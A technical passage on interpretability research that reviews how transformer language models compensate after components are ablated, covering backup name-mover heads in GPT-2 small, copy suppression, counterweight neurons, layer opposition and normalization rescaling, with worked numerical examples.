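Wang and colleagues recognized the backups partly because they already knew that name movers raise the right name's logit. Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, needs no right answer. The experimenter supplies a primary set S, here the three name movers, and measures the effect of ablating every other head u twice:

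d(u) = logits of the intact model − logits with u ablated,

d(u given S) = logits with S ablated − logits with S and u ablated.

The score is the growth in the size of this effect:

growth(u) = size of d(u given S) − size of d(u).

To compute the size of a change d, let p be the intact model's probability for each token and m the average of d weighted by p. Then

size of d = average over prompts of the sum over tokens of p · (d − m)².

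Subtracting m removes any shift shared by all the logits, which has no effect on the probabilities. A head scores zero if it matters equally with and without the name movers, however important it is. Scoring the 141 candidate heads takes 283 runs per prompt in addition to the intact run.

Gong and colleagues also proved that scores computed in the intact model can miss a backup entirely. Their construction has a primary signal q, which is 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is ablated, a backup b and an irrelevant unit n. Both b and n have activation 1, and the output is

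y = q + (1 − q) · b.

| Measurement | Backup b | Irrelevant unit n |
|---|---|---|
| Activation, intact | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient of y, intact | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of ablating it, intact | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of ablating it with the primary set gone | 1 | 0 |

When q is 1, the factor (1 − q) is zero, so neither changing b slightly nor removing it affects y. Any score built from the first three rows must rank b and n equally. When q is 0, y equals b, and only the fourth row distinguishes b from n.

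The proof covers only scores that examine one component at a time, and real backups are rarely as dormant as those in the proof. In GPT-2 small, an experimenter who knows where to look can find signs of the backups in the intact model. The documented backups attend to the right name about six times as strongly as other heads do, and their output sizes tend to vary across prompts with those of the name movers.

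### What the backups are worth

Gong and colleagues then zeroed the two groups separately and together. The intact logit difference was 2.57.

| Heads zeroed | Sum of separate losses | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Zeroing the name movers and the backups together causes a loss of 1.30, compared with 0.28 for the name movers alone and 0.30 for the backups alone. Once the name movers are gone, zeroing the backups therefore adds a loss of 1.02. The interaction is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = +0.72, which is positive, as expected of substitutes. The three name movers hardly substitute for one another, since their joint loss is about the sum of their separate losses. The backups already respond to the zeroing of a single name mover.

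In a further test, Gong and colleagues zeroed the name movers and held the eight backups at their outputs from the intact run to prevent them from responding. The logit difference fell by 0.57 more than the 0.28 it had fallen when the backups could respond. The total drop was therefore 0.85, and the backups' response had prevented about two thirds of it in the earlier test.

### How well growth identifies backups

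Gong and colleagues compared methods for finding the eight backups by computing the chance that each method ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The table includes GradDrop, a variant of attribution that blocks the gradient through one layer at a time.

| Score | Intact model | Name movers ablated | Growth between the two |
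|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation effect | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 |
| Attribution | 0.650 | 0.767 | 0.911 |
| Attribution with GradDrop | 0.665 | 0.779 | 0.938 |

Comparing the two states accounts for most of the improvement, whichever score is used. Because so few of the 141 heads are backups, a figure of 0.941 still leaves many errors at the top of the list. Only four of the eight highest-scoring heads are documented backups, and only six of the top twenty are.

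Wang and colleagues identified their eight backup heads by ablating the name movers, so a method that also ablates them might score well on that list for that reason alone. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list using only the intact model. They looked for heads that attend to the right name and would copy it but contribute little to its logit. They found five, three of which are also on Wang and colleagues' list. Growth scored 0.983 on the second list and the intact ablation effect scored 0.444, so the result does not depend on how Wang and colleagues chose their eight heads.

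The backups become more important in response to the loss of particular heads, not to any sufficiently damaging ablation. Gong and colleagues tested this by searching 5,000 random sets of three heads and keeping the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in damage to the task and in how far they shifted the output. On two sets of new prompts, ablating these 16 sets recovered the backups with average scores of only 0.397 and 0.405, compared with 0.944 and 0.934 for the name movers.

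As a set, the heads chosen by growth are a less convincing substitute for the documented backups. Ablating the name movers together with the top eight heads by growth gave a logit difference that was, on average, 0.99 away from the result with the documented eight. For random sets of eight, the distance was 1.24. A gap of 0.99 is large compared with the total loss of 1.30, although Gong and colleagues describe the match as close.

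### Other mechanisms and other models

No other model has a documented list of backups, so tests elsewhere are indirect. In one, Gong and colleagues ablated four kinds of primary head in GPT-2 small: name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate token heads. They tested each kind with three types of prompt, and measured how much of the recovery depended on each remaining head by holding that head at its intact output. A head's growth correlated positively with its share of the recovery in 11 of the 12 combinations of head type and prompt type, but the average rank correlation was 0.12. It was about 0.2 for name movers and induction heads and close to zero for duplicate token heads.

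They also tested eight models from six other families, with 160 million to 8 billion parameters. In each, they took the four strongest induction heads as the primary set, added the ten heads with the highest growth, and measured how much ablating all fourteen harmed the model's ability to continue a repeated sequence. The harm was 1.9 to 22 times as large as when the ten extra heads were chosen at random.

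This shows that selecting heads by growth finds ones that matter, but it is weak evidence for hidden backups. Ablating a head that is already important in the intact model also adds to the harm, and ordinary scores find such heads. Choosing the ten heads by their ablation effect in the intact model did more harm than choosing them by growth in three of the eight models, and attribution with GradDrop did slightly more harm than growth on average across the families. The large advantage of measuring heads twice has so far appeared only on the IOI task.

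### What backups do to a removal curve

If a behaviour has backups, ablating more components should weaken it slowly while the backups remain and faster once the ablated set includes them. Suppose three primary heads each supply a signal of 1, and three backups together replace 70% of any missing signal, in equal shares. The output then depends on the order of removal.

| Heads removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
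|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primaries first | 3 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Backups first | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Ablating a single primary head reduces the behaviour by 0.3, while ablating a single backup head has no effect. Ranking the heads by their separate effects therefore produces the first row, and the steepest part of the curve comes from ablating the heads ranked last. An experimenter who stopped after three heads would see 70% of the behaviour survive and might conclude that those heads matter little.

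In Gong and colleagues' measurements on IOI, the logit difference was 2.57 with no heads removed, 2.29 with the three name movers removed, and 1.27 with the eight backups removed as well. The average loss per head rises from 0.09 for the name movers to 0.13 for the backups, so the curve bends much less than in the example. Even with all eleven heads removed, the right name still has the higher logit. The eleven heads had directly contributed 3.09 to the logit difference, but removing them lowered it by only 1.30, so other parts of the model were still offsetting more than half of the loss. The logit difference would fall steeply only if the removed set included every component that compensates, and the eleven documented heads don't include them all.

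Wang and colleagues had earlier evidence that their list was incomplete. They searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the isolated 26-head circuit and the full model differently. The largest gap they found between the two logit differences was 3.09, or 87% of the intact value. Most of the sets with large gaps contained heads from several groups.

Gong and colleagues tested the early part of the curve in more detail. As they removed zero, one, two and then three name movers, the average damage from also removing one documented backup rose from 0.046 to 0.059, 0.083 and 0.102. For random heads, it stayed below 0.02. When they scaled all three name movers down in steps of a quarter, each step increased the damage from removing a backup by a nearly equal amount, so there was no threshold at which the backups switched on.

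Outside IOI, the evidence covers only small sets of components. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* reports that in the task about years, MLP 2 overlaps with MLP 3 as well as with MLP 1, which makes MLPs 2 and 3 another pair of substitutes. McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer at a time, so we don't know how compensation in their model changes as more layers are ablated together.

### Which heads are true backups?

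*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* disputes part of Wang and colleagues' list. On 1,000 prompt pairs, it measured how much ablating each of the eight heads lowers the logit difference, first with the name movers present and then with them ablated. A negative number means that ablating the head raises the logit difference.

| Head | Behaviour | Name movers present | Name movers ablated | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
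| 10.10 | like a name mover | 0.11 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| 10.1 | like a name mover | 0.11 | 0.13 | +0.02 |
| 9.0 | like a name mover | −0.02 | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| 10.6 | like a name mover | 0.18 | 0.27 | +0.10 |
| 10.2 | copies both names | 0.05 | 0.31 | +0.26 |
| 11.9 | copies both names | 0.05 | 0.11 | +0.07 |
| 11.2 | favours the wrong name | −0.36 | 0.24 | +0.60 |
| 9.7 | attends to the second "John" | 0.34 | 0.36 | +0.03 |

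Three of the four heads that most resemble name movers have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are ablated. Head 10.2, which copies both names, is the clearest backup. Head 11.2's effect grows the most and changes sign.

The result is surprising because heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 look redundant by another measure. Restoring only 10.10 in a run on a sentence with other names raises the logit difference by 0.48, whereas removing 10.10 from the original run lowers it by only 0.11. Name mover 9.9 shows a similar gap. But if the name movers caused the gap for 10.10, ablating them should have made removing 10.10 lower the logit difference more, and it did not.

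The studies differ in both what they measured and what they wrote in place of the name movers' outputs.

| Study | Replacement for the name movers | What identifies a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | average over sentences with unrelated names | direct effect on the logit difference after the knockout |
| Gong and colleagues | zero | growth in total effect on all the logits |
| *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* | value on one sentence with unrelated names | growth in total effect on the logit difference |

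The difference in measure could explain the disagreement. Suppose a head's direct effect rises from 0.1 to 0.4 when the name movers are removed, but later components would now compensate for 0.3 if the head were removed too. Its total effect is then still 0.1, although its direct effect has quadrupled. Head 9.0 suggests that the two measures do differ, since it passed Wang and colleagues' threshold for a positive direct effect although its total effect is slightly negative. The positions of the heads also fit this explanation. Only one MLP follows the heads in layer 11, which leaves little room for later compensation, and both backups in that layer grew. The three name-mover-like heads that did not grow are in layers 9 and 10, although 10.2 and 10.6 did grow.

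Wang and colleagues' criterion may account for some of the rest. Their threshold of 2% of the logit difference is about 0.07, so a head whose direct effect stayed constant at 0.1 would have counted as a backup without taking over anything.

The choice of replacement seems less likely to be the main cause. Gong and colleagues repeated their ranking with mean and resampled values, which recovered the eight backups slightly better (0.974 and 0.961) than zeros did. But this result is for the eight heads as a group, and could hold even if three of them did not grow. The resampled values also came from random positions in other IOI prompts, not from a matching sentence. Measuring each head's direct and total effects on the same prompts with the same replacement values would settle the question.

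Head 10.6 is the only name-mover-like head on which the evidence agrees. Gong and colleagues found that its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 and its total effect also grew. This growth does not necessarily mean that the head takes on a new role. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that compensating heads already oppose the removed signal in the intact model, and that ablation only releases this opposition.

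## Opposing components and normalization

Part of an ablation's damage can disappear without any component taking over the lost function. If a later component normally cancels part of a signal, removing the signal also removes the cancellation. Suppose component P adds 1 to a logit and is paired with either a substitute, B, which adds 0.7 only when P is missing, or a counterweight, N, which subtracts 0.7 times P's output.

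| State | Output with substitute B | Output with counterweight N |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 |
| P removed | 0 + 0.7 = 0.7 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| P removed, partner held at its intact output | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 − 0.7 = −0.7 |
| Partner removed | 1 | 1 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 |

Removing P lowers the output by 0.3 in both networks, or by 1 if the partner is frozen so that it can't react. The interaction is also +0.7 in both networks (1 − 0.3 − 0 with the substitute and 0.3 − 0.3 − (−0.7) with the counterweight). A positive interaction therefore doesn't prove substitution, and neither does extra damage when the partner is frozen.

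Removing the partner alone distinguishes the two networks, because it has no effect in the network with B but raises the output from 0.3 to 1 in the network with N. If P has already been removed, removing B lowers the output by another 0.7, while removing N does not lower it further.

### A head that suppresses copying

GPT-2 small has two negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, which lower the right name's logit in the IOI task. It seems odd that training would produce such heads. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, examined head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found that it usually improves predictions there. It works in three steps:

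1. Earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the text.
2. The head attends to the earlier occurrence of that token.
3. The head lowers the token's logit.

For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head affected most, and 80% of the sample fitted all three steps. The head's weights also fit this pattern, since for 84.7% of the vocabulary, attending to a token puts it among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowers most. When the researchers ablated everything the head does except this mechanism, 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions remained.

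In the IOI task, the name movers copy "Mary" and head 10.7 suppresses it, so ablating the name movers leaves less copying to suppress. McDougall and colleagues compared every later head's contribution to the logit difference before and after this ablation, and found that the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total increase. This agrees with Gong and colleagues' finding that heads outside the eight documented backups supplied about half of the recovery. McDougall and colleagues also found evidence of copy suppression in models trained without dropout, so this source of compensation does not depend on dropout either.

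### Compensation on ordinary text

The IOI task and the factual prompts used to study the Hydra effect are both narrow. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for compensation across ordinary text. They took a million tokens from the data used to train Pythia-1B, replaced one head's output at a time with its output on unrelated text, and recorded the logit of the correct next token. They defined

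compensation = change in the logit − change in the head's direct contribution.

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and its replacement contributes nothing, the logit should fall by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, the compensation is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda found compensation for many heads in the later layers, and in other models too, including GPT-2 medium and Llama-7B. It was partial on average but varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the ablation raised the correct token's logit. For some heads with large contributions, the size of the contribution hardly predicted the effect of ablating them. They concluded that compensation probably has no single explanation.

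Researchers have identified a neuron-level version of the counterweight mechanism, called "anti-erasure". They ablated a head just before the last MLP of Pythia-160M (head 10.11) and looked for the neuron in that MLP that compensated most on each token. In most cases, this neuron lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. The MLP as a whole usually raised that logit.

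A few neurons can account for much of the compensation. In Llama-7B, the strongest compensating neuron in the last MLP offset at least 10% of head 30.8's contribution in over 40% of the cases examined. However, the layer has 11,008 neurons, and the largest change among that many will always be large. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 40% of the neurons in such a layer change slightly, in both directions, and that these changes largely cancel, so the strongest few can add up to more than the layer's total compensation.

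The strongest neurons also differ between prompts. For head 10.11, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens tested. Ablating a fixed set of these neurons would therefore block much of the compensation on some prompts and little on others.

In another test, they removed nothing and instead added a head's own output to its input, at one, three and five times its normal strength. Head 21.1 of GPT-2 medium then contributed less, roughly in proportion to the amount added. It was evidently responding to how much of the signal was already in the stream, which ablating an earlier source of that signal would also change.

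### Putting ablations on a scale

Ahmad and colleagues argue that this kind of graded response explains compensation in general. An ordinary ablation compares only two states, with and without the component, so it cannot show whether a partner component switches on or responds in proportion to the removed signal. They therefore varied that signal in steps.

Their task was to judge whether a statement is true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each of four models, they found one or two "core" MLP neurons that together carried 53 to 57% of the model's preference for the right verdict. Let a be a core neuron's activation on the current statement, a′ its activation on the partner and m the midpoint between them. A dose λ sets the neuron to

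m + λ · (a − a′)/2.

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its value on the partner statement. Every ablation of the neuron corresponds to some dose. Suppose its activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on the false partner, so m is 4.

| Replacement | Value written | Dose, true statement | Dose, false statement |
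|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 or 2 | +1 | +1 |
| Mean of the two | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Partner's value | 2 or 6 | −1 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 | +2 |

Zero ablation here makes the neuron indicate "false" twice as strongly as a real false statement does, rather than removing the signal. If the activations were 5 and 3, writing zero would give doses of −4 and +4, because the same change is larger relative to a smaller difference. Mean ablation gives a dose close to 0 on average, but in Ahmad and colleagues' data the dose reached a magnitude of 5.1 on some pairs. This may explain some of the variation between tokens that Rushing and Nanda observed.

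### Counterweights and relays

To measure a later neuron's contribution E at a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues first set the core to that dose. They then replaced the later neuron's activation with its value on the partner statement, where the core had the same dose, and recorded how far the model's preference for the right verdict fell. A positive E means that the neuron supports the right verdict, and a negative E means that it opposes it. They propose that

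E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the core's signal and γ is how strongly the neuron responds to that signal. They call a neuron a relay if γ is positive and a counterweight if γ is negative.

One counterweight in Mistral-7B-Instruct has an own term of −0.39 and a γ of −0.40. The formula gives −0.79 at a dose of +1, −0.39 at 0 and about 0 at −1. The measured values were −0.76 at +1 and +0.04 at −1. Removing the core's signal, which takes the dose from +1 to 0, therefore raises this neuron's contribution by 0.40 without changing the neuron's role. If a component switched on only after a loss, its contribution would stay flat at first and then rise.

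The four models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Ahmad and colleagues chose neurons, and directions within heads and MLPs, whose outputs promote or suppress words such as "true", "fake" and "wrong". Of the 81 that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights and 16 were relays. Because they selected candidates by vocabulary, the ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold for the rest of the network.

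Each line was fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested at +½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of the contribution's range. At the new doses, the lines explained between 65% (in Mistral) and 91% (in Llama) of the variance. This required separate own terms for true and false statements. With a single own term, the predictions for Mistral were worse than using each direction's average.

The new doses lay between the old ones, so any smooth curve would have predicted the responses reasonably well. Straight segments joining neighbouring measurements had about a quarter of the squared error of the fitted lines, and a quadratic curve had about a sixth. The response is therefore gradual and close to linear, with a small but real curvature. Beyond a dose of −1 it levels off, and only 10 of the 68 directions stayed on their lines. The law is untested as a description of severe ablations, including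 many zero ablations. The evidence for it also comes mainly from one task, measured at one token.

The weights partly predict the slopes. Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the core's write direction aligns with each later neuron's read directions. The rank correlation between this alignment and the size of γ was between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. The alignment does not give the sign of γ, so it cannot distinguish counterweights from relays. It also correlates about as well with a neuron's effect in the intact model, so it may not be specific to the slope.

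### Are the backup heads counterweights?

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2 small, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Seven of the ten IOI heads in later layers followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Head 10.7 had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89. Next came two documented backups, 11.2 at −0.13 and 10.2 at −0.08, which were also the two backups that grew most in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. Head 10.1, which barely grew there, had a slope near zero. Head 10.6 fits this pattern less well, since it grew in both earlier studies but had no reliable slope here. Those studies also ablated name mover 10.0, which may explain the difference.

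Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the reported backups were counterweights all along, but they define a counterweight only by its negative slope. A component with a negative slope can still support the right answer in the intact model. In Mistral, one direction in an attention head has an own term of 0.30 and a slope γ of −0.08, so it supports the right verdict by about 0.22 in the intact model and by 0.30 once the core's signal is gone. Gong and colleagues would call this direction a backup because it becomes more important after the loss, while Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight.

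Part of the disagreement is therefore about terminology. Both studies found gradual change. When Gong and colleagues scaled the name movers down in equal steps, the backups' importance rose in nearly equal steps. The substantive question is whether some components do nothing until an ablation switches them on. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their law would not describe such a component and that their results do not rule one out.

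One counterweight can also mask another's response. Head 11.10, the other negative name mover, did not respond linearly at first. When Ahmad and colleagues added head 10.7 to the core and controlled it directly, head 11.10's response became almost linear and its slope nearly quadrupled, because head 10.7 had been absorbing most of the change. Ablating one counterweight may therefore make another respond more strongly.

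### Disturbing two core neurons together

If later neurons responded linearly and independently to two core neurons, disturbing both would move them by the sum of the separate effects. In Mistral, disturbing both moved them by more than that sum at the two lowest doses compared, −1 and −3. According to Ahmad and colleagues, the excess arises because when only one core neuron is disturbed, the other still carries part of the signal. The comparison covered nine directions that oppose the right verdict in the intact model.

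The joint effect does not always exceed the sum of the separate effects. In Gemma at a dose of −1, disturbing the core neurons separately raised the later contributions by 0.13 and 0.34 on average, and disturbing both raised them by 0.43, slightly less than the sum of 0.47. At the largest dose, −7, the joint effect was well below the sum in both models: 0.89 against 1.29 in Gemma and 1.52 against 1.97 in Mistral. Compensation from counterweights is limited because the response levels off. If it levels off in the same way as an experimenter ablates more sources of a signal, each further ablation will produce less compensation than the one before.

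### Layers that oppose the layer before

Whole layers can also oppose each other in unablated models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what different layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens of text. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the similarity between adjacent layers' contributions averaged about −0.2 in roughly the first two thirds of the network. For layers further apart, the average was zero or above.

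If two layers write vectors of equal length, a similarity of −0.2 means the later one cancels a fifth of the earlier one. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, the similarity of two random vectors typically differs from zero by only about 0.016, so −0.2 is far from chance. The pattern was missing from OLMo 7B after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%.

To test whether the later layer responds to the earlier one, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the earlier layer's output, as the next layer received it, from zero to twice its normal size. The opposition grew almost linearly with the scale. When they removed the output entirely, the similarity became positive in some cases, most strongly in early layers, which means the next layer added some of the missing content itself. They caution that complete removal puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that this reaction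 may have a different cause.

The next layer corrects the earlier layer's output only in some directions. Patrawala and colleagues computed how the next layer responds to a small push in each direction, concentrating on the 50 directions that were strongest in the earlier layer's output. Where adjacent layers opposed each other, the responses clustered around −1, which cancels a push of 1 completely, and +0.5, which increases it to 1.5. The researchers suggest that a layer outputs several possible features and the next layer removes the wrong ones, but they did not test this.

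These results don't show how much the opposition affects the model's answers, because they come from comparing vectors in the residual stream, not logits. The pattern is absent from GPT-2, so it cannot explain the compensation that follows ablation of GPT-2 small's name movers. In the other families, the pattern suggests that ablating one layer removes both its output and part of the next layer's response to it.

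### How normalization restores part of a loss

A network can compensate even when no later component changes its output. The final normalization divides the stream by a scale proportional to the stream's length, so removing one component's output can rescale every other component's contribution. Suppose three components write (3, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 4), the model divides their sum by its length, and the first number of the result is the logit of the right answer.

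| Output removed | Sum | Length | Logit if the scale stayed at 5.66 | Actual logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 4) | 5.66 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| (3, 0) | (1, 4) | 4.12 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| (1, 0) | (3, 4) | 5.00 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| (0, 4) | (4, 0) | 4.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Removing (3, 0) would lower the logit to 0.18 if the divisor stayed the same, but it also shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and the logit is 0.24. Removing (0, 4), the largest output, raises the logit to 1.00 because that output contributed nothing to the answer but made up much of the stream's length.

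Rushing and Nanda derived the general formula. If S is the scale before the ablation and S′ the scale after it, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · original logit + (S/S′) · change in direct contribution.

For the removal of (3, 0), this gives 0.263 − 0.728 = −0.465. The first term, the amplification of what was already there, can be large even when the scale hardly changes, because logits are often much larger than a single head's contribution. If S/S′ is 1.02 and two tokens' logits differ by 10, rescaling alone adds 0.2 to the difference.

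The same arithmetic shows what can happen in theory when an experimenter ablates many large outputs. Suppose the stream has a component of 3 in the direction of the right answer, plus 16 outputs of length 1 at right angles to it and to one another. The stream's length is √(9 + 16) = 5.

| Other outputs removed | 0 | 7 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the stream | 5.00 | 4.24 | 3.61 | 3.00 |
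| Logit of the right answer | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

The logit rises steadily even though the removed outputs carried no information about the answer and no remaining component changed its output in response. If the outputs differed in length, removing the longest first would shorten the stream fastest. Choosing components by output size can therefore produce more amplification than choosing the same number at random. This is another reason to match controls for the length of the combined output. If the removed outputs were cancelling others, removing them lengthens the stream and the effect reverses.

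Rescaling at the final normalization multiplies all logits by the same factor, apart from any fixed offsets. By itself, this changes the logit difference, the loss and the KL divergence, but not which token ranks first, so accuracy stays the same. However, transformer layers also normalize the residual stream before using it, and a change of scale there can alter what later components compute, which may change accuracy as well.

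### How much of the compensation is rescaling?

Rushing and Nanda tested the effect in real models. They examined the 2% of tokens for which head 11.2 of Pythia-160M made its largest direct contributions. Zero ablation of the head reduced the scale on 100% of these tokens, mean ablation on 98.75% and resample ablation on 90.66%. When they zero-ablated a head in the model's last layer, where no later component could react, the correct token's logit sometimes rose even though the head had been supporting it.

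Across several models, Rushing and Nanda estimated that rescaling offsets about 30% of an ablated head's direct contribution. The figure is a share of that contribution, although they sometimes describe it as a share of the compensation. It also depends on how they averaged. They used only the top 2% of tokens for each head and limited each token's share to between 0 and 100%, because the raw shares were sometimes extreme. For example, shares of −50%, 0% and 300% would become 0%, 0% and 100%, which lowers their average from 83% to 33%. Rushing and Nanda treat the 30% as a sign that the effect is substantial, not as a precise measurement.

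Ahmad and colleagues obtained a much smaller figure for Llama, Gemma and Qwen. They calculated that rescaling could account for at most 4.5% of the change in one prominent opposing component's contribution at a dose of −7, and at most 0.6% at a dose of −1. In half of the cases they tabulated, rescaling would have moved the contribution in the direction opposite to the observed change. Amplifying a negative contribution makes it more negative, and multiplying it by any positive factor cannot make it support the right answer.

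The two figures are compatible because Rushing and Nanda measured the amplification of the whole logit, while Ahmad and colleagues measured only the change in a single later neuron's contribution. Ahmad and colleagues' percentage would therefore leave out any rescaling of the rest of the stream.

The interventions also differ. Rushing and Nanda replaced a whole head's output with one from unrelated text, which usually reduces the norm of the residual stream. Ahmad and colleagues gave one or two neurons a value associated with the opposite verdict, which can increase the norm at large doses. They state that their result does not apply to ablations that delete an output.

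Rushing and Nanda recommend holding the final normalization scale at its value from the intact run, which removes the effect of rescaling from the result. When Gong and colleagues did this in their search for backup heads in GPT-2 small, their method's score rose from 0.941 to 0.983. Rescaling had therefore been obscuring the growth of the backup heads, not creating it.

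## When removal pushes behaviour the other way

An experimenter usually expects an ablation to change behaviour in a particular direction. Removing heads that copy "Mary" should lower the logit of "Mary", and removing features that accompany lying should make a model more truthful. An ablation backfires if the behaviour moves the opposite way, so whether a result is a backfire depends on what the experimenter predicted. For example, removing head 10.7 from GPT-2 small raises the logit difference on IOI. This is a backfire for someone who expected every head in the circuit to support the right name, but not for someone who knows that this head suppresses copying.

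Detecting backfire requires a signed measure, such as the logit difference. Even with one, an average across prompts can hide backfire that occurs on a minority of them.

### Four routes to backfire

In the four small networks below, components A, B, C, D, N and P each output 1, and ablating a component sets its output to 0. The experimenter wants to lower the network's output.

| Route | Output | Intact | After ablation |
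|---|---|---|---|
| The set contains a suppressor | 2 + 2A − 3N | 1 | 2 without A and N |
| A component changes sign | 3B + C(2B − 1) | 4 | −1 without B, 0 without B and C |
| Compensation overshoots | 1 + P − R, where R = 1.5P | 0.5 | 1 without P |
| The model drifts to a baseline | x if D is present, otherwise 0.5 | 0.2 when x is 0.2 | 0.5 without D |

Ablating the members of a set one at a time reveals a suppressor. Removing A alone lowers the output from 1 to −1, while removing N alone raises it to 4, so N is responsible for the rise. Including a suppressor like N is the selection error in the earlier three-unit example and in the "Turkish" feature of Gemma-2-9B, where the ranking score ignored the sign of the effect.

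Ablating components separately cannot show that a component's effect changes sign once another is removed. Removing C from the intact network lowers the output from 4 to 3, as intended, but removing it after B has been removed raises the output from −1 to 0. To detect this, the experimenter has to measure C's effect both with and without B.

Overshoot occurs when later components compensate for more than the removed component contributed. An experimenter can detect it by comparing removal with the later components frozen at their intact values against removal with them free to react. Suppose the intact output is 0.5, which includes 1 added by component P and 1.5 subtracted by a later component, R. Removing P with R frozen lowers the output to −0.5. If R can react, it stops subtracting, and the output rises to 1 because R had been subtracting more than P added. The experimenter also needs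 to freeze the final normalization, since rescaling alone can raise a logit. Rushing and Nanda found overshoot on some tokens of ordinary text.

The direction of drift to a baseline depends on whether the intact model's output is above or below it. Without D, the output is 0.5 for every input, so the ablation raises the output when x is 0.2 and lowers it when x is 0.9. An experimenter can check for drift by repeating the ablation on prompts where the intact model's output is on the other side of the suspected baseline, or by changing the replacement values, which may move the baseline.

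More than one of these routes can operate in the same ablation. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, ablating name mover 9.6 alone raised the logit difference by 0.47, although Wang and colleagues had found that the head's direct effect strongly supports the right name. Since the head's direct effect is positive but its total effect is negative, later components must have more than made up for its loss. The most likely cause is head 10.7, a suppressor one layer later that was not ablated and has less copying to suppress once 9.6 is gone. Freezing head 10.7 while ablating 9.6 would test this explanation.

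### When a larger ablation does less damage

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* also provides the clearest case in which removing a large set of components pushes behaviour the other way. The study paired each of 1,000 IOI prompts with a sentence built on the same template but with three unrelated names. It then replaced the outputs of chosen heads, at every token, with their values on the paired sentence. It did this separately for the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, the other 118 heads, and all 144 together.

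Each value in the last column below is 3.56 minus the fall in logit difference. The values are approximate because Wang and colleagues measured 3.56, the intact model's logit difference, on a larger sample of prompts.

| Heads ablated | Fall in logit difference | Logit difference left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.56 |
| 118 heads outside the circuit | 1.44 | 2.12 |
| 26 circuit heads | 4.75 | −1.19 |
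| All 144 heads | 3.68 | −0.12 |

Ablating every head did less damage on average than ablating the circuit alone, and it did less damage in 860 of the 1,000 pairs. Each average is uncertain by about ±0.15, so the gap of more than 1 between them is not noise.

If the effects of the two groups added, ablating all the heads would lower the logit difference by 4.75 + 1.44 = 6.19. The measured fall was 3.68, which makes the interaction about −2.5. Ablating the 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact. Once the circuit is gone, the effect of ablating them is

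1.44 − 2.52 = −1.08,

which means that removing them raises the logit difference by 1.08. The same heads support the right name in the intact model and the wrong one in the damaged model.

Ablating B first reverses A's effect whenever I(A, B) is opposite in sign to L(A) and larger in size. Geneticists call the equivalent pattern in mutations sign epistasis. *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA* (2025) defines it as a case in which one mutation is beneficial or harmful depending on whether another is present, and reciprocal sign epistasis as a case in which this holds for both mutations. The IOI result is one-sided, because ablating the circuit still lowers the logit difference, by 4.75 − 2.52 = 2.23, when the other 118 heads have already been ablated.

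### Why the full ablation ends near zero

Ablating all 144 heads should leave an average logit difference close to zero. Only heads move information between tokens, and both sentences in a pair end with the same token, "to". Giving every head its value from the paired sentence therefore makes the residual stream at that last token exactly what it would be on the paired sentence. That sentence mentions neither "Mary" nor "John", so the model's output should not favour either name on average.

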